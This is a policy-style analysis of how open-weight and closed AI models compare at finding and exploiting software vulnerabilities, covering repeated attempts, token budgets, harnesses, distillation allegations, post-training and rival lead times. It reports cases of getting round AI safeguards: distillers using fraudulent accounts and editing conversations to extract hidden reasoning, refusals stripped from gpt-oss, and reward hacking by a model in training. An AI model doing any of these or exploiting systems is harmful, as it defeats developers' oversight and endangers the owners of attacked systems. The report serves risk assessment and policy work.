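Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated attempts on a set of programming problems. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one try per problem and 56% with 250. The best single-try result from any model at the time was 43%. The model that scored 43% might also have improved with 250 tries, so the comparison was not on equal terms.

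The result also shows why the formula shouldn't be applied to an average. If the model had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem on every try, it would have solved practically all of them within 250 tries. It never solved 44% of them, so its chance on most of those was probably close to zero.

### Why a crash is a good check

After 100 tries, a computer can pick out the successes if the bugs are memory errors. The testing tool AddressSanitizer stops a program and reports an error when the program touches memory it shouldn't. A tester of Tern, the invented picture library, could open every picture file the model produced and keep only those that triggered the tool. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, consider this check close to perfect. They had earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all were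 real.

Anthropic also made many attempts with its strongest model. Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw during about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The harness assigned each copy of the model a different file to focus on, so most runs were not repeats of the same task and fewer copies reported the same bug.

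Flaws in logic or access rules have no comparable check. If a hospital's records system lets a receptionist open files that only doctors should see, nothing crashes, because the program is running as written. To recognise the flaw, a checker has to know who should have access. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many flaws of this kind, including ways around login screens, but that their ability to verify its findings was no longer near-perfect.

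A second model can review the reports, but it will make mistakes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), which examines this problem for coding and reasoning tasks, notes that some wrong answers pass an imperfect check and that generating more answers does not help separate them from the right ones.

Checking false reports can cost more than running the model. Suppose that in the earlier example, half of all tries by either model produce a convincing false report, and a person needs two hours to dismiss each one. The weak model's 100 tries produce 50 false reports, and the strong model's six produce three. Choosing the weak model saves $47 but adds 94 hours of work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends comparing the total cost of the process at a fixed quality, since a cheaper model with less accurate reports can make triage more expensive.

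### Where more attempts stop helping

If a model has a 0.01% chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts give it about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, and it needs about 20,000 attempts to reach 87%. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution (ACE) on any ExploitBench task, possibly because its chance of success per attempt is similarly low.

Open-weight models solved under 4% of the long security tasks in *SEC-bench Pro* (2026). Only nine of their 2,179 failed inputs were near misses, meaning they crashed the program in the wrong place or in the wrong way, while closed models had 85 among 1,298. Most of the other failed inputs caused no crash at all, so there is little reason to expect that a few more tries would work. But the open-weight models tended to stop early, using their full 90 minutes on just 4.6% of tasks, compared with 23.3% for the closed models, so some of them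 might have got further if they had kept going.

Repeated attempts can also fail in the same way, because a model that misunderstands a piece of code on one run is likely to misunderstand it on the next. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* tested 50 models ten times each on 50 known vulnerabilities, chosen because models found them on some runs and missed them on others. Even on these, the results of repeated runs were more alike than they would be if the runs were independent.

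The study's statistical model allows for this by letting the chance of success vary around its average p. A number κ sets how much it varies, with a lower κ meaning more variation. The chance of at least one success in k tries becomes:

1 − [κ(1 − p)/κ] × [(κ(1 − p) + 1)/(κ + 1)] × … × [(κ(1 − p) + k − 1)/(κ + k − 1)]

The study estimated κ at about 6.8. With that value, the strong model's chance in six tries falls from 88% to 79%, but the weak model's chance in 100 tries falls from 87% to 32%. The weak model's average of 2% then comes mostly from a few flaws that it finds fairly often, and it almost never finds the rest. κ will differ between tasks, but any such similarity between runs does more harm to the model that relies on many tries.

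Using several models helps because they miss different flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small, cheap models, five of them open-weight, on 95 vulnerabilities that the security company AISLE had found with AI. Each model found about 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities in four passes than in one. Four passes with the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 vulnerabilities for $128, while twelve passes split among three cheaper models found 70 for $66.

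Even combined, forty passes from all ten models missed 11 of the 95 vulnerabilities, nine of them in programs written in C. Each rediscovered vulnerability came with two or three other findings to review. Simecek and colleagues also made the task easier than real scanning by telling the scanner which files to examine. They work for or with AISLE, which sells this kind of analysis, and they tested no frontier model for comparison.

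At list prices, a run on AISI's simulated company network costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Opus 4.5, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Cheap retries help less on a real network, where each failed attempt might set off an alarm. An attacker can safely practise on a copy of a program, but rarely has a copy of the victim's whole network.

### Longer attempts

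A larger token budget can also make each attempt longer. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus re-ran it with five times the tokens. At the doubling time Lyptus measured, that gain equals about ten months of progress, more than GLM-5's 5.7-month lag behind the frontier. So a weaker model with five times the budget might make up the whole lag if it gained as much from the extra tokens as GPT-5.3 Codex did.

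An open-weight model may well gain less from a larger token budget than a frontier model does. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular gave older and newer frontier models up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per attempt. Both groups improved, but the newer models made better use of the extra budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The study tested only frontier models, so it doesn't directly show how much an open-weight model would gain. But when AISI raised its token limit, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro kept pace with closed models released a few months earlier.

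Each doubling of the token budget raised AISI's success rates by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. The average run at the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10. The cost per success fell as the budget grew, then rose again because some long runs continued after the model had made a fatal mistake or gone down a dead end. Once the cost per success starts to rise, it is better to start a new attempt than to extend the old one.

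The gains also vary with the model and the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised Cybench scores unevenly across models but brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive work.

### Different models in the same harness

A good harness can organise many attempts, keep notes between them and run the checks. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, Provos argues that the harness matters more for finding vulnerabilities than access to a restricted frontier model. Provos built IronCurtain, a harness that requires the model to test suspected flaws by running code. Using the open-weight model GLM-5.1, IronCurtain found an 18-year-old memory flaw in a widely used library and produced an input that demonstrated it.

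An investigation took about 10 million tokens and cost $150 with Opus or $30 with Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's cheaper model. GLM-5.1 needed an average of 27 million tokens to reach similar conclusions, so, despite its lower price per token, it cost about as much as Sonnet. A smaller open-weight model couldn't run the process. Provos also used the closed model Opus 4.7 to assess how serious the 18-year-old flaw was. These case studies support using open-weight models for discovery, but they don't show how often each model fails.

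*Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) reports how many of 54 vulnerabilities in Java programs different models exploited in the same harness. Three leading closed models exploited 37 to 41, at a cost of $2,429 to $3,051 per model, and the open-weight GLM-5 exploited 35 for $392. But one of the closed models, GPT-5, was six months older than GLM-5, so the close result is consistent with a lag of about half a year.

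Cheap closed models can also do well on narrow jobs. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) used several models to check possible flaws in Pillow, a Python image library. OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini averaged 134 findings per run for $161, while the larger GPT-5.5 produced 127 for $900. The only open-weight model in the comparison, a small version of Qwen, produced 31. The researchers counted these findings before testing them by running the program, so some may be false.

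### Small models and the flaws that Mythos Preview found

In April 2026, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort, tested whether small models could recognise flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Fort gave eight models the function that contained a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, with some context about where its input came from. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and although one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, explained it fully, another concluded that the code was safe.

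The main objection is that Fort had already done most of the search. An operating system contains a huge number of functions, and Mythos Preview had to identify which one might be vulnerable. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on what the models would do in an autonomous scan, and that some prompts contained hints.

A follow-up test strengthened the objection. When Fort showed the models the repaired FreeBSD function, only GPT-OSS-120B called it safe in all three runs, and three models reported a flaw every time. If a model flags the code both before and after the repair, its warning can't be used to tell whether the flaw is there, and a scan of a whole operating system would produce many such warnings.

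In *System Over Model*, Fort responded by using cheap models to scan the complete FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels, the core parts of the two operating systems, rather than hand-picked code. The scanner found the FreeBSD flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* replies that this flaw was a textbook error of a kind models have probably seen many times in training, and that the cheap models didn't rediscover the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

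*System Over Model, Tested*, an independent repeat by clearbluejar, ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but another run changed that result, which shows how unreliable a single run can be. Small models can therefore find at least some of the flaws in Anthropic's announcement, though the evidence is much stronger for the easy one.

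### Equal budgets on Windows

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding comparison, in which seven models looked for flaws in 12 core components of Windows without source code or hints about where to look. Each model could write up to three million tokens per component. The researchers re-ran every reported crash on four fresh machines. GPT-6 Sol, one of the seven models, then rejected false explanations and merged duplicates. People corrected 10 of its 334 verdicts.

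The table gives the number of different bugs that six of the models found across all 12 components.

| Model | Type | Bugs in first 2 million tokens | Bugs in last 1 million | Total | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | 73 | 43 | 116 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 42 | 14 | 56 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 24 | 1 | 25 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | 17 | 2 | 19 | $11 |
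| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 7 | 8 | 15 | $165 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 8 | 5 | 13 | $386 |

DeepSeek's whole search cost $208 and Sol's cost $4,318. DeepSeek also cost less than a third as much per bug, but it was running out of new bugs to find, and only two of the six reports it submitted in the last million tokens described new ones. Sol's budget would have covered about 20 separate DeepSeek searches, which might have found more bugs than one longer search. Kim and colleagues can't tell whether they would have, because they ran only one DeepSeek search per component.

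Their logs also bear on the argument about Fort's tests, because getting to the right code was only part of the difficulty on this software. GLM-5.3 examined 113 of the 154 functions in which at least one model found a bug, but reported bugs in only 13. Opus 5 examined 90 and reported bugs in 52. GLM-5.3 also ran nearly as many experiments as Sol but caused only 76 crashes, compared with Sol's 431. It mostly failed to recognise the flaw or to prove it.

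Frontier models gain from a larger budget too. Sol found more bugs in its last million tokens per component than Grok or any open-weight model found in all three million. Extra attempts can help a weaker model reach a level that a stronger one has already passed, but they won't close the gap if the stronger model gets them as well.

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) expects that the number of tokens a group can process, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit what it can attack. In the Windows tests, the choice of model mattered at least as much as the budget. An attacker limited to GLM-5.3 would have paid about ten times as much per bug as one with access to Sol.

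## Distillation and post-training as routes to open-weight capability

Giving a model more attempts only brings out ability it already has. To catch up with a closed model, the developer of an open-weight model has to train a better one. The developer can train it on records of a stronger model's work, which is called distillation, or on tasks that a computer can grade. American companies accuse Chinese developers of copying from their models on a huge scale. There is fairly good evidence that the copying happened, but much less that it shortened the lag in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

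### Distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate method in which a strong "teacher" model answers prompts and a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the answers. Companies often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, such as programming problems, and saves the replies. For long tasks, it tries to save the full record, including the teacher's reasoning, the commands it ran and the results, because the final answer alone doesn't show how the teacher got there. The developer then throws out refusals, duplicates and failed attempts. It can often identify the failed attempts by running the code. Finally, it trains the student to predict each remaining record, one token at a time.

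A developer that controls the teacher can also use the teacher's probabilities. Before writing each token, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the teacher has written "the program never checks the" and gives "size" 60%, "length" 30% and "header" 10%. The developer can train the student, whose own probabilities are p, to minimise:

−(0.6 ln p(size) + 0.3 ln p(length) + 0.1 ln p(header))

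The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the developer has only the text, and the teacher happened to write "size", the developer can only minimise −ln p(size), and the student learns nothing about the teacher's probabilities for the other two words. Over many samples, training on text averages out to the same result as training on the probabilities, but it needs much more text. Outsiders usually get only text from a closed model, which is one reason copying takes so many exchanges.

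Closed developers can also hide their models' reasoning. Anthropic normally withholds the full reasoning from users, but it says Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to extract some of it.

### Practice on tasks that a computer can grade

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. The developer gives the model a task, lets it make several attempts, grades them automatically and adjusts the model so that the choices in successful attempts become more likely. For example, the task might be to write a picture file that crashes an old version of Tern, the invented picture library, and the grader only has to open the file to check whether it does.

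If the model makes eight attempts at a task and two succeed, a common method scores each success 1 and each failure 0, then subtracts the average, which is 0.25. The successes get +0.75 and the failures −0.25, so training reinforces what the model did in the successful attempts and discourages what it did in the failed ones. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the task.

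Practice works best on tasks that the model can already do occasionally. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, compared with less than 1% for a model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts. Distillation can help by raising the model's success rate enough for practice to start working.

Closed models can also contribute to reinforcement learning without supplying answers to copy. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers. It later accused Alibaba of using Claude to help build practice environments, the simulated workspaces in which a model attempts tasks.

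### Why programming skill helps with security

Finding a security flaw is a lot like debugging because both involve reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it goes wrong and writing a test to check. Long security tasks also require general habits such as managing time and not abandoning a promising idea too early. A model can learn these skills and habits from ordinary programming tasks.

Anthropic reports that, in its own experiments, models distilled from a frontier model gained dangerous cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about security. It gives no figures, so it's hard to tell how large the effect is.

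Programming skill doesn't seem to be enough for building exploits. On Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 scores 67.5% on DeepSWE and 88.3% on Terminal Bench 2.1, two programming benchmarks, while GLM-5.3 scores 66.9% and 88.2%. The two models are also fairly close on CyberGym. But GLM-5.3 solved almost three times as many exploit-building tasks as Kimi K3 on ExploitGym within two hours. Something in GLM-5.3's training other than general programming practice probably made the difference.

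### How Z.ai trained GLM-5.3

Z.ai's technical report on an earlier model, *GLM-5* (2026), describes the full training sequence. Z.ai first trained the base model on 27 trillion tokens of text, emphasizing code and reasoning early on. It then used records of long tasks to extend the amount of text the model could handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 200,000, before moving on to post-training.

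Z.ai says that all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, came from post-training. According to the company, as quoted by Constellation Research, it made the practice tasks less like coding exercises and more like "real units of expert work". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes one task in which the model had to find why a machine-learning system had slowed down, fix it and prove that the fix didn't make the results worse.

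Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. A separate agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded the attempts. Z.ai used a grader's verdicts only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. It also studied the model's attempts at reward hacking and tried to prevent them.

The model card describes GLM-5.3's cyber capability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than Z.ai expected. But Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says Z.ai was surprised by how much the model improved at building exploits, which the company had not intended. If so, training the model to find vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them.

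Two earlier Z.ai models provide similar evidence. Iozzo, in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, compared five open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.7 on four versions of one well-known flaw, including one deliberately made hard to read. GLM-5.1 matched Opus on all four, while GLM-5, which Iozzo says has the same base model, did clearly worse. One flaw is a narrow test, but GLM-5.1 also scored 25 points higher than GLM-5 on CyberGym.

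None of this rules out that Z.ai used distillation. Post-training can include distillation, so the statement that "every gain comes from post-training" doesn't specify how much of the gain came from the model's own practice and how much from training on another model's outputs.

### The copying allegations

OpenAI told a US House committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was using increasingly sophisticated methods to extract results from American models, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has since accused other developers, including Alibaba and Z.ai. On 8 September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, and on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry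 reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

The table gives the volumes Anthropic has alleged. The figure for Alibaba's spring campaign comes from Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, and the figures for Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek's July campaign come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
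|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | Over 150,000 | Not known |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million | Not known |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 13 million | Not known |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
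| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their totals shouldn't be added together.

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the allegations to argue for export controls on chips. Still, the accounts are detailed, and the two companies and the US agencies name several of the same developers, so large-scale copying probably took place.

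None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story, and Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce, replying to the US agencies, called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US. That description of distillation is accurate, but it doesn't address the charge that the companies used fake accounts.

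The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the models improved, and some exchanges had other purposes. Anthropic says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's, though it also saved some of these exchanges for training. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that most distillation is fairly benign work to clean up existing data. It adds that copying can help a developer catch up much faster on a particular skill, especially one for which it has no training process of its own.

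The amount of copying is also a poor guide to cyber ability. Anthropic attributes far more exchanges to Alibaba than to Z.ai, but in Z.ai's own tests Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than GLM-5.3. The comparison is rough because Anthropic watched the two companies for different lengths of time and names only earlier Qwen models as having learned from Claude.

There is little evidence for the widely repeated claim that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* attributes the suggestion to researchers at the company Graphistry. The article offers no evidence of copying beyond similar performance, and Z.ai did not respond. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 only seven weeks after GPT-5.5 came out, so any copying from GPT-5.5 must have been quick. Anthropic's figure for Z.ai doesn't support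 the claim either. If the 17 days were consecutive and ran from June into July, they began after GLM-5.2 came out. They did fall before the release of GLM-5.3, so copying might have contributed to that model.

### Does distillation explain Kimi K3's weak exploits?

Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks in July but never achieved arbitrary code execution (ACE) on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training the model on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so copied exchanges would contain plenty of programming but few exploits, and a model trained on them would be weaker at exploitation than at general programming.

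Copying from a filtered teacher is a plausible explanation for Kimi K3's results, but not the only one. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also strong general models that achieved no ACE on ExploitBench, and nobody attributes that to such copying. Any model with good programming skills and little practice at exploits would probably get similar results. Moonshot may have done less exploit training than Z.ai did.

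Anthropic's experiments are also some evidence against the explanation, since its distilled models gained cyber ability from exchanges that contained little about security. But the models may have gained only easier skills, in which case they would still have been unable to reach ExploitBench's highest level.

It is also unclear how much Moonshot copied from Fable. In July, researchers said the accusation lacked evidence, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). Anthropic's later figure of 23 million exchanges makes copying from Claude more credible, but Anthropic says the customer requests that Moonshot relayed went mostly to Opus. Some of the exchanges must also have come too late to affect Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in mid-July.

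A direct test would be to give Kimi K3 the kind of practice that GLM-5.3 received. If its exploit scores then rose quickly, the problem would have been a lack of practice, and the filters would have delayed the ability only until someone supplied suitable tasks.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They removed the larger version's refusals and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train it on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles.

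After the special training, the model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below that of OpenAI's closed model o3. Neither model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that even the specially trained version did not reach the "High" cyber capability level in its safety framework.

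Wallace and colleagues also tried distillation. They trained gpt-oss on records of successful attempts by an early version of o3, but saw no improvement. This is some evidence against the idea that distillation quickly transfers hacking skill. However, that version of o3 was probably not far ahead of gpt-oss, which had already had extensive training of the same general kind.

Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused tools, gave up on promising approaches and guessed answers. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set, so allowing more attempts was not an easy fix.

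The study was reasonable evidence about gpt-oss in 2025, but it doesn't show that post-training adds little to other open-weight models. A year later, post-training alone made GLM-5.3 much better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits. Z.ai used a larger and more varied set of tasks, whereas Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their data was fairly small and included no real zero-days. GLM-5.2 was also much better at long tasks than gpt-oss, so security training had a stronger base to build on.

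Attackers can also now start from a more capable model. Someone who wanted to specialise gpt-oss had to teach it to build exploits, which GLM-5.3 can already do. A worst-case study today would have to measure how much more capable a model with that ability could become through further training. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

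### What limits on copying or chips could add

Because Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model offers a rough test of whether limits on copying slow rivals down. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil the model, yet GLM-5.3 matched it at building complete exploits after only 4.7 months. GLM-5.2 took 4.3 months to match Opus 4.6, which Anthropic sold to the public and which Alibaba allegedly copied from. If direct access to the stronger model were essential, the lag behind Mythos Preview should have been much longer.

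This comparison covers only one pair of models, so it isn't conclusive. Z.ai might have copied general skills from Anthropic's public models and learned to write exploits through practice, and Anthropic may have missed some attempts to copy Mythos Preview. But the comparison suggests that keeping one model private delays rivals by weeks rather than years.

Anthropic has also made it harder to copy from its public models. In October it said its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, EconoTimes reports. A cut of that size would reduce Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to between 1.5 million and 15 million. That might still be enough, because Anthropic found that distillation could deliver large gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Developers can also buy saved conversations from resellers or copy from another company's model. Anthropic says that when it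 banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

The safeguards also burden ordinary customers. Distillers had edited earlier parts of conversations to recover hidden reasoning, so Anthropic restricted such edits, and some developers had to change their software as a result.

Limits on chips affect both routes. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. Reinforcement learning on long tasks needs a lot of computing because the model has to carry out every attempt. Japan's AI Safety Institute paid about $17 per flaw to run GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. At that rate, a million practice attempts would cost about $17 million, though a developer with its own chips would pay less.

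GLM-5.3 was announced two months after GLM-5.2. If a chip shortage had doubled that time, GLM-5.3 would have trailed Mythos Preview by about 6.7 months instead of 4.7. This is only an illustration, since some of the two months presumably went on work that more chips would not have sped up.

A lasting shortage could matter more than a single delay. If open-weight developers advance at a fraction r of the frontier's pace, the lag grows by 12(1 − r) months a year, or 2.4 months at r = 0.8. But the US already restricts chip exports to China, so the measured lags include any effect of those rules, and only tighter rules or better enforcement would lengthen them. Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite the controls. If that is right, enforcement may be a bigger problem than the rules themselves.

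## Rival developers of closed models

Anthropic could limit who used Claude Mythos Preview by keeping it from the public, but it couldn't control when OpenAI or Google would build a model as good, or who would get to use it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, and the two models performed equally well on some tests.

### The fastest rival sets the limit

Suppose a developer is the first to reach some ability and plans to restrict it for R months. Its n rivals reach the same ability and offer it on looser terms after t₁, t₂, …, tₙ months. The ability then stays exclusive for:

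min(R, t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

The developer controls only R. If R is six months and the fastest rival takes two, exclusivity lasts two months, and extending R to a year would not prolong it.

The more rivals there are, the sooner one of them is likely to catch up with the frontier, even if none is especially fast. If each of three rivals has a 60% chance of taking longer than four months, and their progress is independent, there is a 22% chance (0.6³) that all three take longer. Rivals use similar methods and hardware, so they probably speed up and slow down together, which would raise the 22% somewhat.

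If a rival matches the ability but restricts access just as tightly, the exclusivity continues. Looser access terms range from general release with safeguards to published weights, so how long the exclusivity lasts also depends on which terms an attacker needs.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI tested both models in April 2026. On its hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, Digital Today reports. GPT-5.5 took under eleven minutes to solve one reverse engineering task that might take an expert about 12 hours. On the same set of short tasks, the slightly older GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to The Decoder.

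The 2.8-point difference between the two leaders is best read as a tie, because AISI's two scores for Mythos Preview differ by more than that. The earlier score, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, was 73% on expert-level tasks.

Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts.

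AISI later reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six of ten. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems that no other model had completed, in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, either difference alone could be due to chance. But Epoch AI treats the newer version as the one Project Glasswing's partners received, so GPT-5.5 had tied with a weaker model than those partners were using.

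On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 was clearly behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of the earlier trend on its cyber index, and Mythos Preview about seven months ahead.

Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April that GPT-5.5 was generally available, unlike Mythos Preview. Anthropic's exclusivity therefore ended within weeks for short tasks and for attacks on weakly defended networks, where a rival offered roughly equal ability on looser terms. No rival had yet done so for complete exploits.

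### Later changes of lead

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. The model scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, a test by Irregular that counts only complete multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%.

OpenAI had caught up at building exploits by 14 August at the latest. Scores that Z.ai published that day showed GPT-5.6 Sol within two points of Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and ahead of it on ExploitGym. Since Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, OpenAI took at most 4.2 months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. The real gap was probably shorter, because GPT-5.6 Sol must have existed for some time before Z.ai listed it.

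GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. According to the writer Goryachev, it scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for OpenAI's previous model. By 23 October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were tied at 171 points on Epoch AI's cyber index, so any lead OpenAI gained on that index in September lasted at most 50 days.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, but it came out in November 2025, seven months before Mythos 5. On ExploitBench in May, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5.5 at controlling memory inside the sandbox but got no further. These results put Google behind Anthropic in the spring and perhaps close to OpenAI, but they are too few to estimate its lag in months.

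| Ability | First model | Rival's model | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert-level tasks | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 0.5 |
| At least one complete run of The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 0.5 |
| Exploit building at about Mythos Preview's level | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | GPT-5.6 Sol, by 14 August | At most 4.2 |
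| 171 points on Epoch AI's cyber index | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Claude Opus 5.5, by 23 October | At most 1.6 |

The gaps fit a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

### Zero Energy and leads inside one company

A company's newest model can be as far ahead of its own previous model as it is of a rival's. The clearest example comes from Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range AISI has built. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route to the data, and it follows many of the usual recommendations for defending a network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps and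 that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra completed eleven of its twelve runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

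| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Eleven successes out of eleven are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%, but even 76% would be a very large increase from zero. The increase also came quickly, as OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra less than three weeks after Z.ai had used GPT-5.6 Sol to represent OpenAI's best work. A rival that had just matched GPT-5.6 Sol would have seemed level with OpenAI in August but well behind it in September.

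GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, needed about a third of its predecessor's time and two-fifths of the money on the range, with no improvement in success rate. Measuring the lag only by whether a model can solve the range would therefore treat the two models as equal.

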